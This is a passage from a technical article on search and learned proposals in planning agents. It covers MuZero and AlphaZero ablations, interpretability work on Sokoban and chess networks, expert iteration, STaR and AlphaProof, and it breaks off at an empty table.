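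Yin and colleagues therefore draw one movement per block and repeat it five times, which raises the figure to 37%. With the same world models, cost functions and number of samples, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. So the search, not the world model, caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. DINO-WM reached 94.7% on Push-T and 98.7% and 100% on two navigation tasks without a learned policy.

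When Yin and colleagues shrank the Gaussian's width to 0.45 in one of the world models, the improvement disappeared. So even this generic starting point contains some information from recorded behaviour, since its width comes from the training movements and its block length from the way the world model was trained. But that information describes how the robot moves, not what it should achieve, so the same Gaussian can serve any goal within range.

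Success on Push-T is 94.7% here but 0% for PILOT's planner without subgoals, largely because PILOT's goals are farther away. Yin and colleagues allow at most three plans of 25 steps each, whereas PILOT's medium-length tasks take an expert 110 to 129 steps. Using one world model and a generic search, Du and colleagues found that success on Push-T fell from 78% with goals 10 steps away to 74% at 25 steps, 44% at 50 and 24% at 75.

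## MuZero with its parts removed

The robot systems above learned their policies from human demonstrations. MuZero starts with random networks and learns its predictor, policy and value function from its own play. It uses tree search to choose moves during training, to give the policy better moves to imitate, and to choose moves after training. Researchers have switched off each of these uses separately. They have also kept the search but removed the policy that guides it.

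### How the tree search works

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three learned functions. The first converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, the predictor, takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the reward and the next hidden state. The third outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state.

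To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, with the current state at the root. Each simulation adds one new state to the tree:

1. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the branch with the highest selection score, until it reaches a branch it has not opened before.
2. The predictor computes the reward and the hidden state at the end of that branch, and the third function computes a policy and a value there.
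3. The search passes the result back up the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every branch along it.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples a move according to the visit counts, so the moves the search visited most are the most likely to be chosen.

The selection score for an action a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

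Q(a) is the average value the search has found through that branch so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the policy's probability for the action, n(a) is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the total visits to all branches at that point. The factor c is about 1.25 in small searches and grows slowly in very large ones. The first term favours branches that have turned out well, while the second favours branches to which the policy assigns high probability and shrinks for each branch as the search visits it more.

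An unopened branch has a Q of 0, so only the second term can get it opened. Suppose the best of the other branches has a selection score of 0.6. The search will then open a move to which the policy gives 5% after about 90 simulations, a 1% move after about 2,000, and a 0.1% move after about 54,000. With 800 simulations, the policy largely decides which moves the search considers at all. (During training, MuZero mixes some random noise into the policy at the root, which gives unlikely moves an occasional chance.)

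As in AlphaZero, the value function scores each opened branch, so a simulation can stop at the first new state.

### Searching during training and searching afterwards

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Five were games: 9×9 Go, Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes. The other three involved controlling simulated bodies: swinging a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand up. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

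| Search during training | Search when tested | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead only | None | 46.7% |
| Full search, only to produce targets for the policy | None | 68.5% |
| Full search, only to choose moves | None | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | None | 90.3% |
| Full search for both | Full search | 100% |

On the median task, a fully trained policy acting without search keeps about 90% of MuZero's score. A policy trained with only a single step of lookahead scores lower by nearly half of the scale. Most of the competence ends up in the proposal distribution, much of it because the policy learned from the search's results, a training loop known as expert iteration.

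The medians hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores of the three middle versions, all tested without search:

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for moves only | Search for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
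| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |

Searching at test time mattered a lot in only two tasks, Acrobot and Go. In Go, the full program won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the policy alone won 40%. The difference was smaller in Sokoban, where the full program solved 97% of puzzles and the policy alone solved 85%.

The search that trains a good policy can be quite shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps ahead and still got reasonable results in Sokoban and Go, while deeper trees worsened performance in Minipacman. MuZero learned an effective policy in Ms. Pacman even when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning, even those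 that seem to.

More search after training helped little. On the seven tasks other than Go, using search at all added about 7 percentage points. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the standard agent's. Schrittwieser and colleagues had likewise found that performance across the Atari games levelled off at around 100 simulations, and suggested that an inaccurate predictor was the cause.

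Hamrick and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned predictor with the game's own simulator. In Ms. Pacman, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, although the simulator contains information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Across all seven tasks, however, the median gain was only about 2 points. On most of them, a better predictor could apparently do little to improve the trained agent.

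### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Results from full-size Go give a very different impression of how much search helps. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, searches with the exact rules of the game instead of a learned predictor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports Elo ratings for the program with five seconds of search per move and for its network without search, always playing the move it gave the highest probability. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

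| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The proposal network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds for a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program.

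On the same scale, the improvement from 40% to 72% against Pachi is worth only about 230 points. Some of the difference must come from the smaller board and the much smaller search of 150 simulations per move. The measure also matters, because a policy that already solves 85% of its puzzles can gain at most 15 percentage points from search, whereas a rating has no ceiling. Test-time search therefore seems to help most on tasks that are still far from solved when training ends. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the same contrast within MuZero. In Go, its play kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training.

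The same network also guides AlphaGo Zero's search, so the 2,130-point gain measures how much search adds to good suggestions, not how well search works without them.

### Taking the policy out of the search

Hamrick and colleagues also tested the opposite combination, search without the policy's suggestions. They replaced the trained agents' tree search with breadth-first search, which opens every action at one depth before going deeper. This search chooses the action that leads to the highest value it has found.

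Performance collapsed as soon as the agents did any breadth-first search, whether they used the learned predictor or the perfect simulator. The simulator forecasts every move correctly, so search with the simulator relied on only one learned part, the value function.

In Sokoban, an agent that searched with only five simulations did substantially worse than one that played the policy's moves with no search. The player has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once. The searching agent then picks the action whose resulting position has the highest value.

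Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors in the value function. MuZero learns values from positions in its own play, so its estimates are less reliable after moves its policy would rarely make. A search that opens every branch evaluates many of these positions, and because it chooses the highest estimate, it tends to choose overestimates.

Suppose a position has one good move, with a true value of 0.8, and four poor ones, each with a true value of 0.3. The value function is accurate for the good move, which the policy usually plays, but its errors on the poor moves have a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that at least one poor move looks better than the good one is about 36%. This is almost certain to happen several times in a 30-move solution, and in Sokoban a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. If the policy gives each poor move a probability of 1%, a tree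 search with 25 simulations will rarely try one, so the errors do little harm.

Best-of-N sampling had the same weakness in the server example, where a larger search mostly found more of the scorer's mistakes. A good policy saves time and also protects against this weakness by keeping the search to options that the value function can evaluate accurately.

Breadth-first search also differs from MuZero's search in two ways that make a single overestimate more damaging. It keeps the maximum value from each branch, where MuZero takes the average, and it chooses the final action by value, where MuZero uses visit counts. The missing policy may therefore explain only part of the collapse. Still, the experiment shows that a perfect predictor, a systematic search and a value function trained for the right objective do not necessarily make a competent agent. The search would not need the value function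 if it could reach the end of every game, but all except the smallest games have too many branches for that.

### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues used Minipacman to test the common expectation that planning helps most in unfamiliar situations, where habits fail but a model of the world still applies. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placed them in new ones, some of a kind absent from training.

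With the learned predictor, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. With the simulator, the gains were somewhat larger, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But performance levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator's predictions were perfect, the remaining errors came from the policy and the value function.

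Planning therefore contributes less to generalisation than one might expect. Search with a perfect predictor only partly compensates for a policy and value function that don't generalise to a new maze. Hamrick and colleagues point out that when they do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a predictor at all.

The objective was the same in every maze. A new objective would probably be harder to handle than a new maze. For example, if an agent were told to stay close to the ghosts, its value function would be wrong about nearly every position, including familiar ones, and its policy would mostly favor moves away from them.

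### What MuZero's predictor knows

MuZero's predictor would be a problem for that agent too. Because it learned only to help predict rewards, values and good moves, its hidden states need not describe the game. Researchers call a predictor value-equivalent if it gives the right values, whatever else it gets wrong. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a fairly small model can meet this standard for a restricted set of policies even if it would be inadequate as a general model of the environment.

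In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues measured how restricted that set is. They trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the predictor forecast for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence would really earn.

For actions MuZero itself would take, forecasts were very accurate a few steps ahead but got steadily worse further out. The researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely MuZero was to take it. Forecast errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because MuZero's behaviour became more predictable and its data less varied.

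In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, predictors from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because searching longer will not help an agent find a good but unfamiliar policy if its predictor cannot rate that policy as good.

He and colleagues then tested planning directly. They kept MuZero's tree search but replaced the policy's probabilities with equal ones and the value function with random play inside the predictor. This tested the policy's role more cleanly than breadth-first search did, because the rest of the search stayed the same.

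With the learned predictor, the unguided search partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the policy's guidance helped more than it did with the true model, except in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the researchers also confirmed that the policy steers the search towards sequences where the predictor's errors are smaller.

With the true model, the gap between guided and unguided search tended to close quickly as the number of simulations grew. So on small tasks like these, with few actions, a generic search with an accurate model can largely do without learned proposals. MuZero's difficulty is that its model learned from data its own policy collected while pursuing one objective.

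So MuZero's predictor depends on its training objective both for what it learned to output and for which actions it forecasts well. If someone attached a new scoring rule, the search would move towards the action sequences that the predictor forecasts worst.

He et al. suggest that a predictor trained to forecast the agent's observations could generalise better than MuZero's when data are scarce. Hamrick et al. had already added such a training signal to MuZero. It made the predictor slightly more accurate and usually sped up early learning, but it did not change the overall pattern of which uses of search mattered. They did not test whether the improved predictor could be used for a different objective.

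Search can still be useful when the predictor is inaccurate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns its hidden states back into pictures, to show what it was predicting. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the predicted boards grew blurry after about twenty moves but broadly followed the real game. In three Atari games, the predictions stayed close to reality for about five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero predicts in training. Small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, often blurred or disappeared.

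The predictions were also generally worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered. Guei and colleagues found that planning corrected many of the errors and that MuZero still played well, although very large search trees reduced its strength. This fits the results of He and colleagues if the search stays mostly among familiar positions, which the policy guides it toward.

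### Tests from 2026

Recent work on robots and simulated bodies has mostly confirmed the 2020 findings, but it attributes more search failures to the value function. *Motus2* (2026), which presents a world model for robot hands, repeats a small part of the ablation by testing the robot with and without extra policy training, and with and without best-of-N planning at test time.

| | No planning | Planning |
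| --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Further trained policy | 72.5% | 75.0% |

Training the policy helped three times as much as planning, but each figure comes from only 40 trials. Planning accounts for one extra success in each row, and training accounts for three in each column. Although the pattern matches the earlier one, differences this small could easily be chance.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that uniform random search over long action sequences can fail with high probability even if the predictor and the value function are both perfect. As in the combination lock, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, and almost all of them contain bad moves. A perfect value function doesn't help if every sampled sequence ends badly. This result challenges the common assumption that search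 fails mainly because predictors are inaccurate.

The paper also compares two learning agents, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 plans by searching over short action sequences, which improves its results. MR.Q normally acts from its policy alone, and adding the same kind of search made its results worse, even though its predictor is more accurate than TD-MPC2's. Predictor accuracy therefore does not determine whether search will help.

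In a further experiment, the researchers collected training data with search instead of the policy, and the value function began to overestimate future reward. Search during training thus worsened the kind of error that Hamrick and colleagues had seen ruin a search after training.

One remedy is to correct the value function while the agent plans. The agent in *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) makes temporary copies of its policy and value function before each action. It trains both copies on imagined futures that start from the current state, then acts with the improved policy. As the policy shifts towards actions it rarely chose before, the value function learns about those actions too.

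On several difficult control tasks, this agent was competitive with TD-MPC2. Gao and colleagues also took an agent trained to make a simulated humanoid walk and varied how much computing it used per decision. Its performance rose smoothly with more computing, whereas MuZero's did not on most of its tasks. The gains depended strongly on updating the value function along with the policy. The agent still starts every decision from a policy and a value function learned for that task.

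## A Sokoban network that plans without a separate search

MuZero's policy learned from a tree search, and on many tasks it kept most of its strength when researchers switched the search off. The network may have learned to link each familiar kind of position to a good move, or it may do some searching of its own before it outputs a move. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, with no search attached during training or afterwards.

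The standard Sokoban levels have four boxes and four targets on a walled grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from everything beyond it.

### A network trained only on reward

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update these numbers, each combining a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before every move, then outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

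The network earned 10 points for solving a level, gained a point for each box moved onto a target, lost a point for each box moved off one, and received a small penalty for every step. It had no outcome predictor, no search and no human examples. Guez and colleagues judged planning by the network's behaviour and looked for three signs of planning.

The first was success on new levels. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of them. The next best network solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%. Although DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

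The network also learned from fairly little data. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. A smaller version, with one layer run once per move, had a gap of 33.5 points. If the networks were mainly memorising levels, we would expect the larger one to have the larger gap.

The network also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by making the player stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that the network was not acting from pure habit, which should give the same answer however much time the network has. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps.

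A large enough collection of rules of thumb might still pass all three tests, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC network and fitted linear probes to it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and it far outperformed a probe that used the board itself.

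When the answers are drawn as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the player has moved. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. In some levels, the network first forms a short route that would block the player's way and then replaces it with a longer one.

Some test levels had one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box beside a target at its entrance. If the network pushes the nearer box onto its target first, it blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of these levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two extra steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. This fits a search that works back from the far end a few squares at a time.

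A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. If g is the list of numbers at a square, the probe scores direction k as w_k · g, where w_k is a list of weights. The researchers replaced g with

g + w_k

which raises the score for that direction by |w_k|². They tried this on 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, marking the short path "never" and the start of the long one with the right direction. In the last layer, this made the player take the long path and solve the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For routes along which the player pushes a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

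These were simple, handmade levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used hard standard levels and redirected a box in 49% of attempts. That rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the network's weights. The network stores its plan in "path channels", each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops in four ways, which overlap in time:

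1. Weights that detect boxes and targets start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension weights carry these back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can grow.
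4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

To test the third mechanism, the researchers forced the negative numbers to be positive. In the channels for distant moves, this prevented the erasure in 85% of cases. When they wiped what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%, compared with 11% for the remaining channels. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar structures.

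The extension weights amount to part of an outcome predictor, because they encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. So training on reward alone produced some knowledge of how the world works, in the same weights that build the plan.

### Whether the goal is a separate part

Part of the goal, the location of the targets, is an input to the network, so moving the targets changes the plan without retraining. Someone who wanted the boxes lined up along the north wall might only need to draw four targets there.

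The goal of connecting boxes to targets is built into the weights that start and stop routes at boxes and targets, rather than supplied as an input. When Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with no player to push the boxes, it still formed routes from boxes to targets. It is not obvious how this mechanism could represent a different goal, such as visiting every square without touching a box. The experiments on altered plans changed the route to a target, not the goal of reaching one.

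Even the network's preference for short routes has no separate mechanism. The reward penalizes every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record a route's length. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. To show this, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

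The paper describes the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The network's internal standard for a good plan differs from the reward used to train it, though the difference is harmless in this case. No single component contains that standard, so an engineer would have to change weights throughout the plan-building process to alter it.

### Real search or a good imitation

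A sceptic could say that the network only imitates search on levels like those it trained on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues themselves concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find any representation of a plan's value, and extra time did not help the network most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore the most positions.

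The 2025 work undermines that conclusion, because it found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. It also argues that the strength of a route's numbers serves as a rough value. The network therefore appears to meet the 2024 paper's definition of search, at least for routes. How the network decides which box to work on is still unexplained, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

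The sceptic's best evidence comes from simple zigzag levels, which the network solves up to a size of 15 × 15 but fails from 16 × 16 upward, however much time it gets. A general search algorithm would only need more time on a larger level. The network fails because the numbers in its path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain these numbers by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. The procedure is therefore more general than the failure suggests, although training had tuned the strength of those weights to small boards. The network still fails on much larger levels, and multiplying the weights by more can make its plan chaotic.

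There is also evidence that the network takes extra steps to gain time to compute. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers the score. The plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing the player to pause six times at the start eliminates about 75% of the early circles. This delay would not help a network that only looked up habits.

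The network found another way round when Bush and colleagues added a wall across its planned route, but it sometimes kept to its old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. Overall, the evidence supports a real but short-range search specialised for Sokoban.

### A chess network that finds the move and drops it

Habit and search can exist in the same network. The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, like MuZero's, learns from the results of a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information up to seven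 moves ahead and along more than one line of play.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

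The researchers then adjusted one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 other puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. So a learned preference for safe play, probably sensible in most games, was overriding moves that the network had already found.

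### Search inside the proposals

An outer search can correct some of these errors. In 97% of the puzzles whose solutions Leela's policy dropped, Leela's value function rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy's move. With enough tree search, the full engine recovers the solutions.

Guez and colleagues report a similar trade-off on their hardest Sokoban levels. A DRC network with nine layers solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, guided by the small one-layer version, solved 94% but took 10 hours. Levin tree search can continue until it finds a solution, while the network's internal search is limited.

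These findings make it harder to divide a planner's competence between its proposals and its search. When the outer search is switched off, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero, some of the policy's remaining strength may come from a search inside the network rather than from habits. In Millidge's terms, training can amortise a way of searching as well as a set of answers.

The internal search is efficient partly because it is specialized to Sokoban, planning forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues see this specialization as an advantage of letting agents learn their own planning method instead of giving them a standard one.

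The same specialisation becomes a problem if the objective changes. Suppose an engineer uses the DRC network to supply moves to an outer search whose objective is to keep every box off the targets. On an unfamiliar level, the DRC network would probably work out a new route to the targets and propose moves along it, whereas a network that had only learned habits might suggest fairly aimless moves.

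## Expert iteration: training the policy on what search finds

Hamrick and colleagues found that search helped MuZero more during training than afterwards. In training, the search improved on the policy's suggestions, and the policy then learned to imitate the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber named this loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. Expert iteration lets a planner produce its own proposal distribution instead of copying one from people.

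### The loop in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues call the policy network the apprentice and the tree search the expert. On a 9×9 board, each round had four steps:

1. The apprentice played games against itself, which supplied a set of positions.
2. The expert searched each position and recorded how often it visited each move.
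3. The apprentice trained to reproduce those proportions.
4. The expert used the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

The network is much faster than the search, and it can apply what it has learned to positions that no search has examined. The first expert was a tree search without a network, so the loop needed no human games.

With guidance from the apprentice, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Expert iteration also trained a better network than REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from wins and losses.

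The finished program then played MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. It won 75.3% of the games when both programs used 10,000 search iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the finished program took.

### The loop in AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for AlphaGo Zero and then extended it to other games with AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random networks and used tree search to choose the moves for both sides. For every position in a game, this produces the search's move probabilities π and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network outputs its own move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result.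 Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the forecast of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, and it differs from KL(π ‖ p) only by an amount that the network cannot affect. Training therefore moves the proposals towards the search's choices.

Under MuZero's selection rule, which closely resembles AlphaZero's, training the policy on one search's results can help the next search find a strong move sooner. Suppose the policy gives a very strong move a probability of 2%, and the best alternative has a selection score of 0.6. A search with 800 simulations first tries the strong move after about 570 of them and can then use most of the rest on it, perhaps 200, or a quarter of the total. If the policy learns to give the move a probability of 25%, the next search will try it after about four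 simulations.

This search would miss a move to which the policy gives a probability of only 1%, so the policy would never learn that move without the random noise that AlphaZero and MuZero add during training.

The gain from any one round can be small. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), search makes new games slightly better than those already in the training data, and the new games gradually replace the old ones. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that the value estimates must be accurate enough for the search to select better moves.

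In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its training had made it far more selective about which positions to examine.

### Self-training for language models

A language model can run a version of this loop without a tree search, by writing solutions and keeping the ones that reach the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They had thousands of questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions to show the model as examples. The model wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the solutions with correct answers. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

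The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked for a solution that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the solution as if it had found it unaided. In their analysis, the model with the hint acts as a proposal distribution that may be better at finding useful solutions than the model without it.

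| Version of GPT-J | Commonsense questions | School math problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on answers without solutions | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR checks only the final answer. The commonsense questions have five options, so a guess is right about 20% of the time, and some bad reasoning gets into the training data. More varied sampling made the trained models worse, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

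### What several rounds add up to

One round of best-of-64 sampling makes an answer at most 64 times as likely. If the model then learns to reproduce the winners perfectly, the next round starts from the improved distribution and can multiply the probability again. Four rounds allow an increase of up to

64⁴ = 16,777,216

or about 17 million-fold, which is 24 bits.

Repeated rounds with perfect distillation are also exactly equivalent to one round with a larger sample. If a share F of the model's answers score below some level, a share F^64 of the winners do. After four rounds the share is F^(64⁴), the same as after one round of sampling that picks the best of about 17 million answers. The trained model, however, can produce such an answer in one attempt. The payroll plan from the earlier example, which needed about 32 bits from the search, would take six rounds.

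Real training doesn't reproduce the winners perfectly, and it needs many of them in each round. But it can also exceed the 64-fold limit, because what a network learns from one problem may help it on others. After one round of STaR with hints, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%.

The loop also amplifies the scorer's mistakes. In the server example, one answer in 10,000 recommended deleting all the backups, and the simulator wrongly ranked it highest. If each round of best-of-64 were distilled perfectly, that answer's probability would rise to 0.6% after one round, 34% after two and over 99.99% after three. Board games and formal proofs suit expert iteration partly because their rules determine who has won or whether a proof is valid.

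### Why the loop can fail to start

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete plan is then correct about once in a million attempts. If the score is only pass or fail, the chance that 64 samples include a success is about

64 × 0.000001 = 0.0064%

Otherwise, all 64 plans score zero, so the model has nothing to imitate and the next round starts from the same policy. It would take about 16,000 rounds on average to find the first success.

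A graded score changes this completely. If the score counts correct decisions, the best of 64 plans gets about 15 of the 20 right. Suppose the model trains on many such winners and learns to make each decision correctly as often as they do, about 76% of the time. Its chance of producing a complete plan rises from one in a million to 0.4%. After a second round, the chance is about 37%. (These increases exceed 64-fold because the model learns each decision separately instead of copying whole plans.)

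Easier problems can also start the loop. If a plan has only five decisions, 64 samples include a success 87% of the time, and what the model learns may carry over to longer plans. STaR without hints learned addition this way. Its accuracy on sums of a given length generally stayed poor until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

The starting model still needs some ability. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

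### Theorem provers

Automated theorem proving has the same difficulty, since a proof is either valid or not. Many provers work in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. The prover proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and Lean runs it and returns what remains to be proved. Lean is therefore a perfect outcome predictor for a single step. But a tactic can be almost any string of text, so the search needs something to suggest good ones.

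*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, which adapts AlphaZero's loop. Before the loop began, the network trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, so its first proposals weren't random. To supply problems for the loop, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but the prover could still train by trying to prove or disprove them.

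A program called the matchmaker chose which problems to attempt. It favoured new problems and those with a mixed record, and gave less priority to problems that the prover always solved or never did. This kept the loop near the limit of the prover's ability, where it succeeded often enough to learn but still had room to improve. The matchmaker also allowed a longer search for problems with recent failures. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into training.

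For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can run the loop again on that problem alone. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler versions, and the prover trains on these along with the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, success rates rose as follows:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
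| Short search | 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% |
| Long search | 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. The extra training found proofs that the long search had missed, but it used far more computing, so the table doesn't establish that it is more efficient.

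A much smaller prover, Reaper-1, shows more clearly how the loop changes the proposals. *REAP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) trained this 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 competition problems, in five stages of tree search and imitation. Over those stages, the search limit rose from 512 to 8,192 simulations per attempt. The paper tested the model on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems.

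| | Before the loop | After four stages | After five stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
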